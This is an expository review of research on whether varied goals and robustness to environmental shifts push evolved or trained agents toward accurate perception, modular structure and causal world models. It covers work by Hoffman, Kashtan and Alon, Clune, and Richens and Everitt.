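The variety of goals matters more than their number. The first set of simulations used random payoff functions, many of them nearly alike, so its results don't show that accuracy requires hundreds of goals. A second set used just two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped. Accurate perception won in 10% of simulations when the two were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by half, and in every simulation when they overlapped by a tenth.

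The perception that evolved was accurate but very coarse. With 2,000 goals, 82% of the agents divided the 11 quantities into a group of five and a group of six. Such an agent always ranks a red quantity and a green one correctly, but it can't tell 1 from 5.

The simulations also assume that perception and goals are separate. Each agent has to use the same colours for every goal, and it can calculate the best colour for each goal without having to evolve that ability. Selection determined what the shared perceptual system was like, but the researchers had already decided that there would be one. (Experiments on evolved modular circuits test whether changing goals can produce separate parts in the first place.)

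### Perceptions that describe and direct

The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a signal that both describes the world and directs action a "pushmi-pullyu representation", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, indicates that there is food and summons the chicks to eat it. Similarly, the egg-tuned frog's green indicates moderate salinity and prompts the frog to lay eggs. When the frog is hungry, the prompt is useless, and the description helps little because green covers both a good pool for larvae and a bad one.

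Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), considers when representations become decoupled from particular actions. Sterelny calls a response narrow-banded if a perception always leads to the same action, and broad-banded if the organism has many possible responses to it. Sterelny calls an environment translucent if the features that matter to the organism correspond only in complex, one-to-many ways to the cues it can detect, so that one cue is not enough to settle what to do.

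Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, uses this idea to build a counterexample to Hoffman. The paper first reproduces Hoffman's result in a model. One part of an organism perceives a cue between 0 and 1, such as the ripeness of a banana, and sends one of four colour signals. Another part receives the signals for three items and always picks the highest-ranked colour. When the payoff peaks in the middle of the cue's range, the best interface perception has an average payoff of 0.67, and the best order-preserving one has 0.48.

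Martínez then adds a second source of information, based on bark beetles that choose trees by both smell and bark colour. The payoff is now highest at a smell value of 0.2 if the bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light. The perceptual part detects only the smell, but the part that chooses also receives the bark colour, so it can pick the lowest-ranked signal for dark bark and the highest-ranked for light bark. The payoff is 0.66 with the order-preserving perception and 0.44 with an interface perception designed to track both peaks. The order-preserving perception gives the higher payoff whenever the peaks are more than about 0.15 apart.

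Some of these gaps come from how the organism acts rather than how it perceives. In the first model, the order-preserving organism must always choose the highest colour, so it picks rotten bananas over ripe ones. The order-preserving perceiver in the simulation by Mark and colleagues could prefer a middle colour and lost by a much smaller margin. In the bark beetle model, only the order-preserving organism uses the bark colour when it chooses. Martínez shows that accurate perception with flexible action beats tuned perception with rigid action, but does not test tuned perception with equally flexible action.

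### When perception can change with the goal

Hoffman's side seems not to have published a reply to Martínez, but Hoffman's collaborators answered a similar objection. John Hummel argued that if the best quantity were 50 today and 75 tomorrow, an organism with accurate perception would outcompete one with an interface. Singh and Prakash reply in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that nothing in principle prevents an interface from adapting to the new payoff just as quickly.

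This reply works if the perceptual system can change whenever the goal does. A frog that could recolour the pools for each of its three goals would average 7.2, compared with 6.1 for the order-preserving frog. The recolouring frog would see the same pool differently depending on what it wanted, so varied goals would not make its perception independent of them.

Berke and colleagues argue that human perception does not change with a person's goals. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. An earlier experiment seemed to show that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when researchers gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the issue remains controversial, and their conclusion is conditional on perception being unable to change with goals.

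Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023), in *Fusions of Consciousness*, reject this condition. They point out that a single stimulus can produce several perceptions at once, as when a person stroking a kitten both sees and feels it. They add that goals can direct attention, which may prompt the senses to supply more detail. The kitten example does not show that perception changes with goals, since the person could see and feel the kitten in the same way whatever they wanted. The point about attention is more relevant, but Berke and colleagues already allow that goals direct attention.

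The kitten example is more relevant to another condition, that the perceptual system must be too limited to handle each goal separately. Berke and colleagues accept that if an organism can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension could specialise in one task. Singh and Prakash think evolution probably produces a compromise, with several representations but fewer than there are payoff functions.

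Suppose the frog had three two-colour senses, one for each goal. The egg sense would pick out levels 2 and 3, the larvae sense levels 1 and 2, and the shrimp sense levels 3 and 4. The frog would average 7.2 without changing how it perceives. An observer who could read all three senses could work out the exact salinity, since level 2, for instance, is the only one that suits both eggs and larvae. The frog would have complete information about salinity even though none of its senses represented salinity itself. If a new goal required level 1, the frog would need some way to combine its senses to find it.

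An organism may be able to maintain three extra senses, but probably not 2,000. The pressure towards a shared, accurate description therefore depends on how many distinct goals the organism has relative to how much it can store. Berke and colleagues think humans have so many goals that their perception is probably highly accurate, while a dung beetle may have so few that the interface theory fits it. Hoffman and colleagues also believe humans have countless payoff functions, but they argue that the senses group these into tens of thousands of units, which people experience as objects. Neither group measures the number of goals or the storage capacity of a real organism.

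An artificial agent may not meet either condition. In Wentworth's theorem, the first holds because the regulator must write its summary before it learns which game it will play. But training a goal-conditioned policy network can let the goal affect the layers that process observations, unless the designer keeps the goal out of those layers. A large network may also have room to store separate answers for many of its training goals.

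## Modular structure in networks evolved under changing goals

Berke and colleagues designed each of their simulated agents to use one perceptual system for all its goals. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, had already tested whether a shared part can evolve in a network that starts without one. They switched repeatedly between goals that combine the same sub-problems in different ways, which they called modularly varying goals, and the networks evolved a separate part for each sub-problem. Other researchers have since produced similar parts without changing the goal, and one team tried to replicate part of the 2005 result and failed.

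### One circuit, two goals

Kashtan and Alon's simplest networks were logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Each circuit received four binary inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and had to answer a question about them. The questions used XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match:

- Goal 1 is (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*), which is 1 when both pairs differ.
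- Goal 2 is (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*), which is 1 when at least one pair differs.

A genetic algorithm designed the circuits. It started with a population of randomly wired circuits and scored each one by how often it gave the right answer. It then made more copies of the best circuits, randomly mutated the wiring of some copies, and repeated the cycle. In some runs the goal stayed the same, and in others it switched every 20 generations. The circuits had no input indicating the current goal.

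*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical circuit from each kind of run. With goal 1 fixed, evolution produced a circuit of 10 gates with no separable parts. With switching goals, it produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules. Two of the modules compute *x* XOR *y* and *w* XOR *z*, and the third combines their results.

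The non-modular circuit was no smaller than a modular one, which also needs only 10 NAND gates for goal 1, four for each of the two XORs and two for the AND. Kashtan and colleagues say that evolution under a fixed goal finds non-modular solutions because they are far more numerous and usually closer to optimal. In this example, their greater number seems to be enough to explain the result.

Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks with eight inputs, arranged like the pixels of a retina. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half as a right object. The goal alternated between detecting "left AND right" and "left OR right". The networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs.

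To measure modularity, researchers divide a network into groups of nodes and compare the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share expected by chance:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{L}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *L* is the total number of connections, *L_c* is the number inside group *c*, and *d_c* is the number of connection ends at that group's nodes. If two triangles of nodes are joined by a single connection, for example, each triangle has three of the seven connections and half the connection ends, so *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. An algorithm searches for the division into groups with the highest *Q*. Random networks can score above zero, so Kashtan and Alon rescaled the measure to be about 0 for a random network and 1 for the most modular one possible.

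Whether modules evolve depends on how the goals are related. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), varying the environment at random did not produce modules. Kashtan and colleagues report that modularity is quickly lost under a fixed goal, even when a simulation starts with a modular solution, because so many of the possible mutations connect one module to another and some of them raise fitness.

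### What the circuit keeps and what it rewires

The two XOR modules output *a* and *b*. The final module has three gates, and the table shows one way to wire them for each goal.

| Gate | Inputs for OR | Output for OR | Inputs for AND | Output for AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *a* | not *a* | *a*, *b* | not both |
| 2 | *b*, *b* | not *b* | *a*, *b* | not both |
| 3 | Gates 1 and 2 | *a* or *b* | Gates 1 and 2 | *a* and *b* |

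Switching the circuit between goals requires moving only two wires, one into gate 1 and one into gate 2. The eight gates that compute *a* and *b* stay the same.

The eight gates resemble a belief because they compute a fact about the input that is the same under both goals. The other three resemble a goal because they determine what the circuit does with that fact. Switching between goals also makes the belief-like part more complete. Under goal 1 alone, the answer is 0 whenever *w* and *z* match, so a circuit only has to be right about *x* and *y* when *w* and *z* differ. Under goal 2 alone, it only has to be right about *x* and *y* when *w* and *z* match. A single module that serves both goals has to be right about *x* and *y* in every case.

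But an XOR module is not a world model in the sense used here, because it describes the present input and predicts nothing. It also computes only what these goals require. Kashtan's doctoral thesis describes organisms as learning, in their genomes, the subgoals that different environments share. If a new goal depended on whether *x* matched *w*, the circuit would have no module for it.

The rewired part is even less like a goal in an agent. The circuit has no input that selects the goal, so mutation and selection have to rewire it over several generations each time the goal changes. A goal-conditioned policy would take the choice between AND and OR as a fifth input and respond immediately.

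Whether the parts that are kept correspond to beliefs also depends on what the researchers chose to vary. If they had always used AND to combine the two halves, but had alternated between asking whether *x* and *y* differ and whether both are 1, selection would have favoured keeping the AND and rewiring the part that computes a fact about *x* and *y*. Changing goals can favour a boundary between what stays constant and what changes, but that boundary separates beliefs from goals only if the facts the network needs stay constant while their use changes.

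### Why switching leads to a shared solution

Kashtan and colleagues explain the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The evolving system is a matrix *A*, which turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. With two inputs, the first output is *a*₁₁ times the first input plus *a*₁₂ times the second. Fitness is

$$F(A)=F_0-\lVert AV-U\rVert^2-\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2$$

where *V* holds the inputs, *U* holds the desired outputs and *F*₀ is a constant. The middle term penalises wrong outputs. The last is a small cost for large entries in the matrix.

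Suppose the goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The first output is right whenever *a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂ = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. The solution with the smallest penalty is ½ and ½, because the penalty squares each entry, so one large entry adds more to it than two small ones. Evolution under this goal therefore ends with a non-modular system, in which each output depends on both inputs.

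If the goal alternates with a second one, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), the system must also satisfy *a*₁₁ − *a*₁₂ = 1. The only solution to both equations is *a*₁₁ = 1 and *a*₁₂ = 0. The first output then depends only on the first input and, by the same reasoning, the second output depends only on the second input, so the system is modular.

In the model, the entries change in whatever direction raises fitness fastest. If *a*₁₁ and *a*₁₂ both start at 0, they move to about (½, ½) under the original goal, then to about (1, 0) after the switch. These values satisfy both goals, so further switches change almost nothing.

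Switching goals also speeds up evolution. Under a fixed goal, the system quickly reaches the line of solutions, but then drifts very slowly along it towards the solution with the lowest penalty, because only the small penalty term drives that movement. If *ε* is 0.01, the drift is about 200 times slower than the approach. When the goals alternate, moving along one goal's line reduces the error on the other goal, so the system changes quickly in every direction.

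Kashtan, Noor and Alon had already found this effect in simulations, reported in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*. They compared the median number of generations a random population needed to reach a perfect solution with and without goal switching. For logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal. A goal that takes 100 times as long as another when fixed therefore takes only about four times as long with modular switching. Random switching helped only in some cases.

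The solvable model makes clear that switching favours whatever solution the goals share, whether or not it is modular. Kashtan and colleagues note that if a non-modular matrix happens to satisfy every goal, evolution converges on that instead. In larger systems, two unrelated goals usually have no shared solution, and switching leaves the system doing badly at both. Modules evolve in these experiments because the researchers choose goals that a modular system can satisfy. (Nayebi's later work includes a related result for tasks that divide into blocks.)

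This is also why modularity fades once the goal stops changing. The squares of the entries add up to 2 in the modular solution and 1 in the non-modular one, so the modular system is slightly worse at either goal alone. An agent trained on many goals might lose its shared structure in the same way if later training concentrated on one of them and a specialised solution scored a little better.

In *Facilitated Variation*, organisms that evolved under modularly varying goals could adapt to new goals with very few genetic changes, but only if those goals were related to past ones. They could do this because a mutation at certain "trigger" positions altered one module and barely affected the others.

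### Modules under a single goal

Modules can evolve without varied goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks on the retina task with "left AND right" as the only goal. In 50 runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, to reflect the material and energy that real connections require. Each run lasted 25,000 generations. The researchers then tested how quickly networks from each condition that solved the task perfectly adapted when the goal changed.

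| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with nodes that solve each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

To find out why this happens, Clune and colleagues searched for high-performing networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, which explains why selection for performance alone does not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Results were similar when cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length, and combining connection costs with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.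 In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues confirmed that connection costs lead to modularity and found that they also lead to hierarchy.

The solvable model also includes a penalty on connections, but it favours the non-modular solution because it applies to the sum of squared connection strengths rather than the number of connections. Two connections of strength ½ have a smaller sum of squares than one connection of strength 1, so this penalty can spread the computation over more connections, whereas penalising their number concentrates it in fewer.

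Mutations alone can have a similar effect. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, point out that most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. They argue that real mutations are closer to multiplying it. In their simplest example, two numbers must add up to 1. The population spreads along the whole line of solutions when mutations add, but gathers near (1, 0) and (0, 1) when they multiply, because a number close to zero barely changes when multiplied, so it tends to stay there.

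Friedlander and colleagues then evolved a pair of matrices whose product had to match a modular target. The matrices reached high fitness under both kinds of mutation, but they became modular only when mutations were multiplicative. This happened without changing goals or penalizing connections, as long as selection was not so strict that it blocked the search.

These pressures can separate a system's parts without making each part compute the right function. In the solvable model, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally sparse, and both turn the inputs (1, 1) into a first output of 1. With (0, 1), the system copies the wrong input, but its output is still correct because the two inputs are equal. When the inputs are (1, −1), it outputs −1 instead of 1. Sparseness doesn't favor either solution, but the alternating goal rules out the wrong one. Goal variation and sparseness therefore have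 different effects, even though both can raise *Q*. This difference doesn't show up in the retina task because a network is given all 256 possible patterns, so even one goal determines what counts as an object on each side.

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) raises a different problem for changing goals as a general explanation of modularity. The genes that organise a fruit fly's body segments form a robust module, but the demands on those segments probably do not keep changing in a modular way. It is also unclear how often natural environments vary modularly, though bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks.

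In one set of simulations, networks of 10 genes evolved to settle into one pattern of active and inactive genes. Selection then favoured networks that could also settle into a second pattern from a different starting state. Half the genes had the same activity in both patterns. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and in a longer test it stayed high for at least 10,000 generations. The modules tended to separate the genes that kept the same activity from those that changed. When every gene differed between the two patterns, modularity did not rise.

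Espinosa-Soto and Wagner present this as an alternative to changing goals, and it shows that the demands need not alternate over generations. But their networks still had to meet two overlapping demands. The starting state determined which pattern to produce, much like the goal input of a goal-conditioned policy. In that respect, their networks resemble an agent trained on many goals more closely than Kashtan and Alon's circuit does.

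Researchers have proposed other causes as well. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists noise in how genes translate into traits, for example.

### A failed replication

A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to reproduce the retina experiment. They report in *Introduction*, a post about their project, that the networks were non-modular whether or not the goal alternated. They tried different mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. The replication was not exact, because they used a simpler selection method than Kashtan and Alon, but they argued that a general effect should survive such small differences. They did not attempt the logic circuits.

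They suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals favours networks fine-tuned for that particular switch. A non-modular network might, by luck, need even fewer changes than a modular one to get from AND to OR. They proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set with the same sub-problems, and never repeating one, so that fine-tuning would give no advantage. This is like giving the delivery robot too many goals to store in a table. They also acknowledged that their algorithm might have been unable to find the modular solutions.

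Clune and colleagues provide evidence that the original result does not fail completely. Using almost the same networks and task, they got modular networks by switching goals, without a connection cost, though the effect weakened when the goals changed too slowly. The solvable model also predicts that very slow switching will act like a fixed goal. The effect looks real but dependent on the details of the simulation, so it is risky to assume that it carries over to other kinds of training.

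### Networks trained by gradient descent

Modern neural networks mostly learn by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection slightly to reduce error. Few studies seem to have directly tested alternating goals in such networks, but recent studies have examined training on several tasks at once.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers to compute five functions of two numbers *a* and *b*: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). They silenced each connection in turn to see which functions it affected, and scored how far each layer's important connections specialised in particular functions. At the end of training, the median score in the deepest layer was 0.28 without a penalty on connections and 0.88 with a strong penalty on their absolute size.

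Training on several tasks therefore produced little specialisation without a pressure for sparseness. Penalising the squares of the connection strengths instead gave larger and less specialised subnetworks, as one would expect from the solvable model, which favours two values of one half over a one and a zero. Shi and colleagues also extracted subnetworks from a trained network and joined them to compute *a*(*a* + *b*) without further training, which is good evidence that the parts are reusable.

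The specialised parts developed mainly in the later layers, while the early layers remained shared across tasks. This resembles the evolved circuit, where shared modules come first and the goal-specific part comes last. But a connection that affects all five functions might contribute to one shared fact or to several unrelated calculations, and the specialisation score does not distinguish the two.

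*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also obtained modular connections with a different penalty, one based on a model of noise.

A high *Q* is weak evidence that the parts of a network do separate jobs. Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost raised *Q* even on a task with no separate sub-problems, detecting whether any four pixels were on. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that, in the small networks it examined, the parts specialised in different functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. It is also possible to overlook separate functions by examining units one at a time. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) found tasks that used separate combinations of units in networks where most individual units contributed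 to both.

The AI Safety Camp team hoped that varied objectives, perhaps together with connection costs, could give a reinforcement learning agent an explicit "goal module", with its navigation skills stored elsewhere. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) shows that raising a penalty instead led agents in simple navigation tasks to develop separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. Raising it further made the networks rely increasingly on goal information, until they used nothing else. Beyond a certain penalty, their performance collapsed.

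## Robustness to changed environments requires a causal model

A designer can also keep an agent's goal fixed and change its environment. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that performs almost optimally under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of everything that influences its reward. They present the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Unlike the results on evolved circuits, it holds regardless of how the agent learned or how it is built, but it requires several strong assumptions, especially about the range of changes.

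### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a set of variables linked by causal mechanisms, each with a finite number of possible values. The agent makes a decision, and its utility, the score it tries to maximise, depends on the decision and on some of the variables. An outside observer then tries to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. The theorem assumes that:

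- The agent makes a single decision, which affects the utility directly but does not affect any environment variable that matters to the utility. Labelling a photograph fits this description. Steering a car does not, because steering changes where the car is.
- The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, which includes every common cause of the variables on it. The agent itself may see only some of them.
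- No single policy is optimal for every distribution of the variables. If one were, the agent could be robust without knowing anything about its environment.
- The agent copes with every mixture of "local" interventions on all the variables.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred when it chooses its policy.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of exceptions, so the theorem holds for "almost all" environments.

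A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables. It might set a thermometer's reading to 20, add 5 to every reading, or swap "on" and "off". More general interventions can make one variable depend on another, but they can't make the ice depend on the lamp if the lamp already depends on the ice. Knowing which of these interventions are possible would therefore require the graph that the observer is trying to find. A mixture carries out one of several local interventions, each with a stated probability. The required shifts also include hiding some of the agent's inputs.

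Here, "almost all" means that if someone drew the environment's probabilities and utilities at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. In one exception, a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average, so the agent can be optimal without knowing that the variable exists.

Under these assumptions, an observer who sees an optimal agent's policy after every shift can work out the complete causal graph over the variables upstream of the utility, along with all its probabilities. A variable is upstream if a chain of causal arrows leads from it to the utility.

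Transportability theory, an earlier approach to adapting to shifts, considers agents whose assumptions are all causal knowledge. Using such agents to prove that robustness requires causal knowledge would be circular, so Richens and Everitt place no restriction on how the agent arrives at its policies.

### Finding the point where the choice flips

The proof is easiest to follow with two hidden variables. Suppose a robot can take a ramp or a lift. The ramp earns it 2 points when clear and 0 when icy, while the lift always earns it 1. The ramp's advantage over the lift is therefore +1 when the ramp is clear (*Y* = 0) and −1 when it is icy (*Y* = 1). A heater under the ramp may be on (*X* = 0) or off (*X* = 1). The robot can't see the ice or the heater.

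If staff switch the heater on, the ramp is clear with probability 0.8. The ramp's average advantage is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so an optimal robot takes it. The observer doesn't know the 0.8 and can infer only that the probability is above one half from this choice.

To learn more, the observer mixes two interventions. With probability *q*, staff switch the heater on, and otherwise they make the ramp icy. The robot knows *q* but not which of the two has happened. The ramp's average advantage is now

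$$0.6q-1(1-q)=1.6q-1,$$

which is zero at *q* = 0.625. The robot takes the ramp above that value and the lift below it. (The appendix to the paper states this inequality the other way round, but at *q* = 1 the heater is certainly on and the ramp is best.)

The observer can work backwards from the point where the robot's choice flips to the probability that the ramp is clear. If the choice flips at 0.625, the advantage *g* must satisfy 0.625*g* = 0.375, so *g* is 0.6. The advantage is the probability that the ramp is clear minus the probability that it is icy, so the ramp must be clear with probability (1 + 0.6)/2, or 0.8. This resembles the adjustable bet, except that the observer varies the odds instead of the prize, and the goal never changes.

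The same method gives the remaining probabilities. When the heater is off, the lift is the better route, so the observer has to mix that intervention with one that favours the ramp.

| Intervention with probability *q* | Intervention otherwise | Choice flips at | Ramp's average advantage at *q* = 1 | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch heater on | Make ramp icy | 0.625 | 0.6 | With the heater on, the ramp is clear 80% of the time |
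| Switch heater off | Make ramp clear | 0.833 | −0.2 | With the heater off, the ramp is clear 40% of the time |
| None | Make ramp icy | 0.781 | 0.28 | The heater is normally on 60% of the time |

The last row uses the results of the other two rows. If the heater is on with probability *h*, the ramp's average advantage without intervention is 0.6*h* − 0.2(1 − *h*). Setting this equal to 0.28 gives *h* = 0.6.

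The table also shows the direction of causation. Switching the heater on or off by hand changes the chance of ice, so the heater influences the ice. If instead a sensor turned the heater on whenever ice formed, switching the heater by hand would not change the chance of ice, and the observer would conclude that the heater has no influence on it. The robot's choices would not show how the ice affects the heater, because the heater would make no difference to the robot's points. But if the robot could see the heater, it would use the heater as a sign of ice, and the theorem would cover that relationship too.

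The general proof works the same way. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and moves upstream, using interventions that leave one unknown probability at each step.

### Agents that make small mistakes

A trained agent is unlikely to be optimal after every shift, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose regret is at most *δ* after any shift. The observer can then recover an approximate causal model. When *δ* is small, the largest error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to *δ*.

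A robot with a regret of up to 0.1 points can take either route when their average scores are within 0.1 of each other. With the heater-on mixture, its choice could flip anywhere between *q* = 0.5625 and *q* = 0.6875, so the observer's estimate of the probability of a clear ramp would be between 0.73 and 0.89. Halving the regret bound to 0.05 narrows this range to between 0.76 and 0.84. A robot that always takes the lift never falls short by more than 1 point, so an observer who knows only that a robot's regret is at most 1 can't infer anything about what it has learned.

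Regret can also hide weak causal relationships. With a regret of 0.1, the estimate of how often the ramp is clear with the heater off would lie between 0.33 and 0.45. That range doesn't overlap with the one for the heater being on, so the observer can be sure that the heater matters. But if the ramp were clear 75% of the time with the heater off, the estimate could lie between 0.68 and 0.83, and the observer would have to leave the arrow out. The recovered graph may therefore miss weak arrows, but it won't contain false ones.

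Errors can also grow as the observer works back from effects to their causes. To find out how often the heater is on, the observer divides by the difference the heater makes to the ramp's advantage, which is 0.8 in the example. If the heater changed the chance of a clear ramp by only one percentage point, the observer would divide by 0.02, which multiplies any error by 50. The "almost all" condition rules out heaters with no effect, but not heaters with a tiny one. So the theorem guarantees an accurate model only if regret is small compared with the weakest effects in the environment.

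Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two binary hidden variables, a random causal direction between them, random probabilities and a random utility function. A simulated agent chose at random between its two actions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in utility between the actions before the shift, the method still found the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

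This shows that the method tolerates mistakes in very small environments. It provides no evidence about what agents learn in training, because the researchers calculated the simulated agent's choices directly from the true probabilities.

### One goal can be enough

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Someone who has a causal model that includes all common causes can calculate the optimal policy for any utility function over the same variables, after any intervention the graph allows. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

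Together, these results mean that choices made for one goal can contain the information needed for others. For example, the observer of the ramp robot could advise a second robot with a goal the ramp robot never had, which is to earn a point by correctly guessing whether the heater is on. The second robot should normally guess "on", which is right 60% of the time. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could help explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence.

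But the ramp robot might be unable to make the guess itself. Like the robot that runs on a table of stored answers, it could store only the flipping points and have no way to turn them into probabilities. The theorem also can't show that an agent's estimates stay the same when its goal changes, because the agent has only one goal.

The fixed goal also determines which variables the model covers. Suppose the heater sometimes trips a fuse in the workshop, and the fuse has no effect on the robot's points. A perfectly robust robot doesn't need to know about the fuse. If its goal later changed to keeping the workshop lit, it might have to learn about the fuse from scratch. The converse result therefore helps only with new goals that depend on variables that causally affect the old one. Varying the goal can extend the model to other variables, though it leaves some causal relationships undetermined.

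The result also depends on which variables the observer chooses. A post titled *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* considers applying the method to a person's or a language model's beliefs about health. One observer might ask about sodium intake and blood pressure, and another about dietary habits and life expectancy, and they would recover different graphs from the same agent. The post therefore calls the result an implicit causal model of behaviour and describes the name "world model" as misleading. This seems fair, because the proof never refers to how the agent itself divides the world into variables.

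### How many changes the agent must survive

Mixtures of local interventions can give the variables any joint distribution by forcing each combination of values with the required probability. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out that the broader the set of shifts, the less realistic the agent becomes.

For each variable, the proof covers every way an intervention can fix all the others, and the number of ways grows very quickly as variables are added. With 20 variables that each have two values, there are 524,288 ways to fix the other 19. The agent must perform well in these cases and in mixtures of them, even if many would never arise in practice.

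Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment, so they need to understand how it affects the patients' diseases and symptoms. The example is convincing evidence that the doctor needs some causal knowledge. To meet the theorem's conditions, though, the doctor would also have to cope with changes that no treatment could produce. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

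The assumption that the agent knows the shift is also unusual. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents learn about changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent receives the intervention as a direct input. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same idealised assumption. It defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls the agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every shift.

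One of the researchers who proved the theorem replied in a comment on the post that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so an agent that adapts without being told of the shift must also have learned a causal model. The logic is sound, but such agents may not exist. Suppose staff make the ramp either clear or icy and don't tell the robot, which has no sensors. It must behave the same way in both cases, so it will fall short by at least 0.5 points in one of them. Good sensors could help, but only to the extent that they reveal the change.

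Even extensive observation may not reveal what has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads three-quarters of the time. Someone might be turning over half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads. Both would produce the same frequency of heads, but the relationship between the original result and the altered one would differ. The paper shows how an agent can plan while keeping a joint probability distribution over the state of the environment and the shift. The agent starts with a causal model, however, so this does not show that training would produce one.

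The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Ordinary records of two variables usually fit either causal direction, as with the ice and the lamp. If an agent learns only from such records, no training method can guarantee robustness to interventions on both variables without a further assumption or another source of data. Richens and Everitt describe causal discovery as a hidden part of the problem of adapting. Rewarding robustness encourages an agent to learn the causal structure, but it can do so only if its experience contains enough information.

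### When actions change the environment

The original theorem assumes that an agent's actions do not change its environment, so it does not cover most robots and game-playing agents. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says that this assumption restricts the theorem to a very limited set of tasks. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, because they had made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

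*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves such an extension. "Mediation" means that an action affects the utility through the environment. For example, a sprinkler controller gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using water. Running the sprinkler affects the utility directly, through the penalty, and indirectly, by wetting the grass.

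Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, works through a small example. An agent's action influences a variable *B*, which influences a variable *A*, and the agent earns a point if its action matches *A*. When the observer forces *B* to be 0, the action no longer affects *B*, so the problem becomes like the one with the ramp, and *A* is 0 with probability 0.7. The observer then randomly applies either this intervention or one that forces *A* to be 1. The agent's choice flips when the probability of forcing *B* to be 0 is 5/7, and the observer can calculate the 0.7 from that value.

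Forcing *B* to take a value also removes the action's effect on *B*, so this method cannot measure that effect. The workshop paper assumes the observer already knows which variables the action directly influences, and with what probabilities. This is a significant gap, because a world model is supposed to predict the results of actions. The paper also assumes the agent is exactly optimal, and describes the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

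The gap is smaller in tasks with many steps. The observer can treat the previous action as another environment variable and recover its influence on the present state. If the environment's rules stay the same over time, this gives the whole transition function. The observer still must know any effects an action has within the same step.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also identify conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to calculate optimal policies for the other agents in its environment. Ceriscioli lists as an open question how different kinds of training affect causal knowledge.

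### Does adding a causal graph help?

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, found that whether giving a network a causal graph makes it more robust depends on what the network can observe. One might expect the graph to help if robustness requires causal knowledge.

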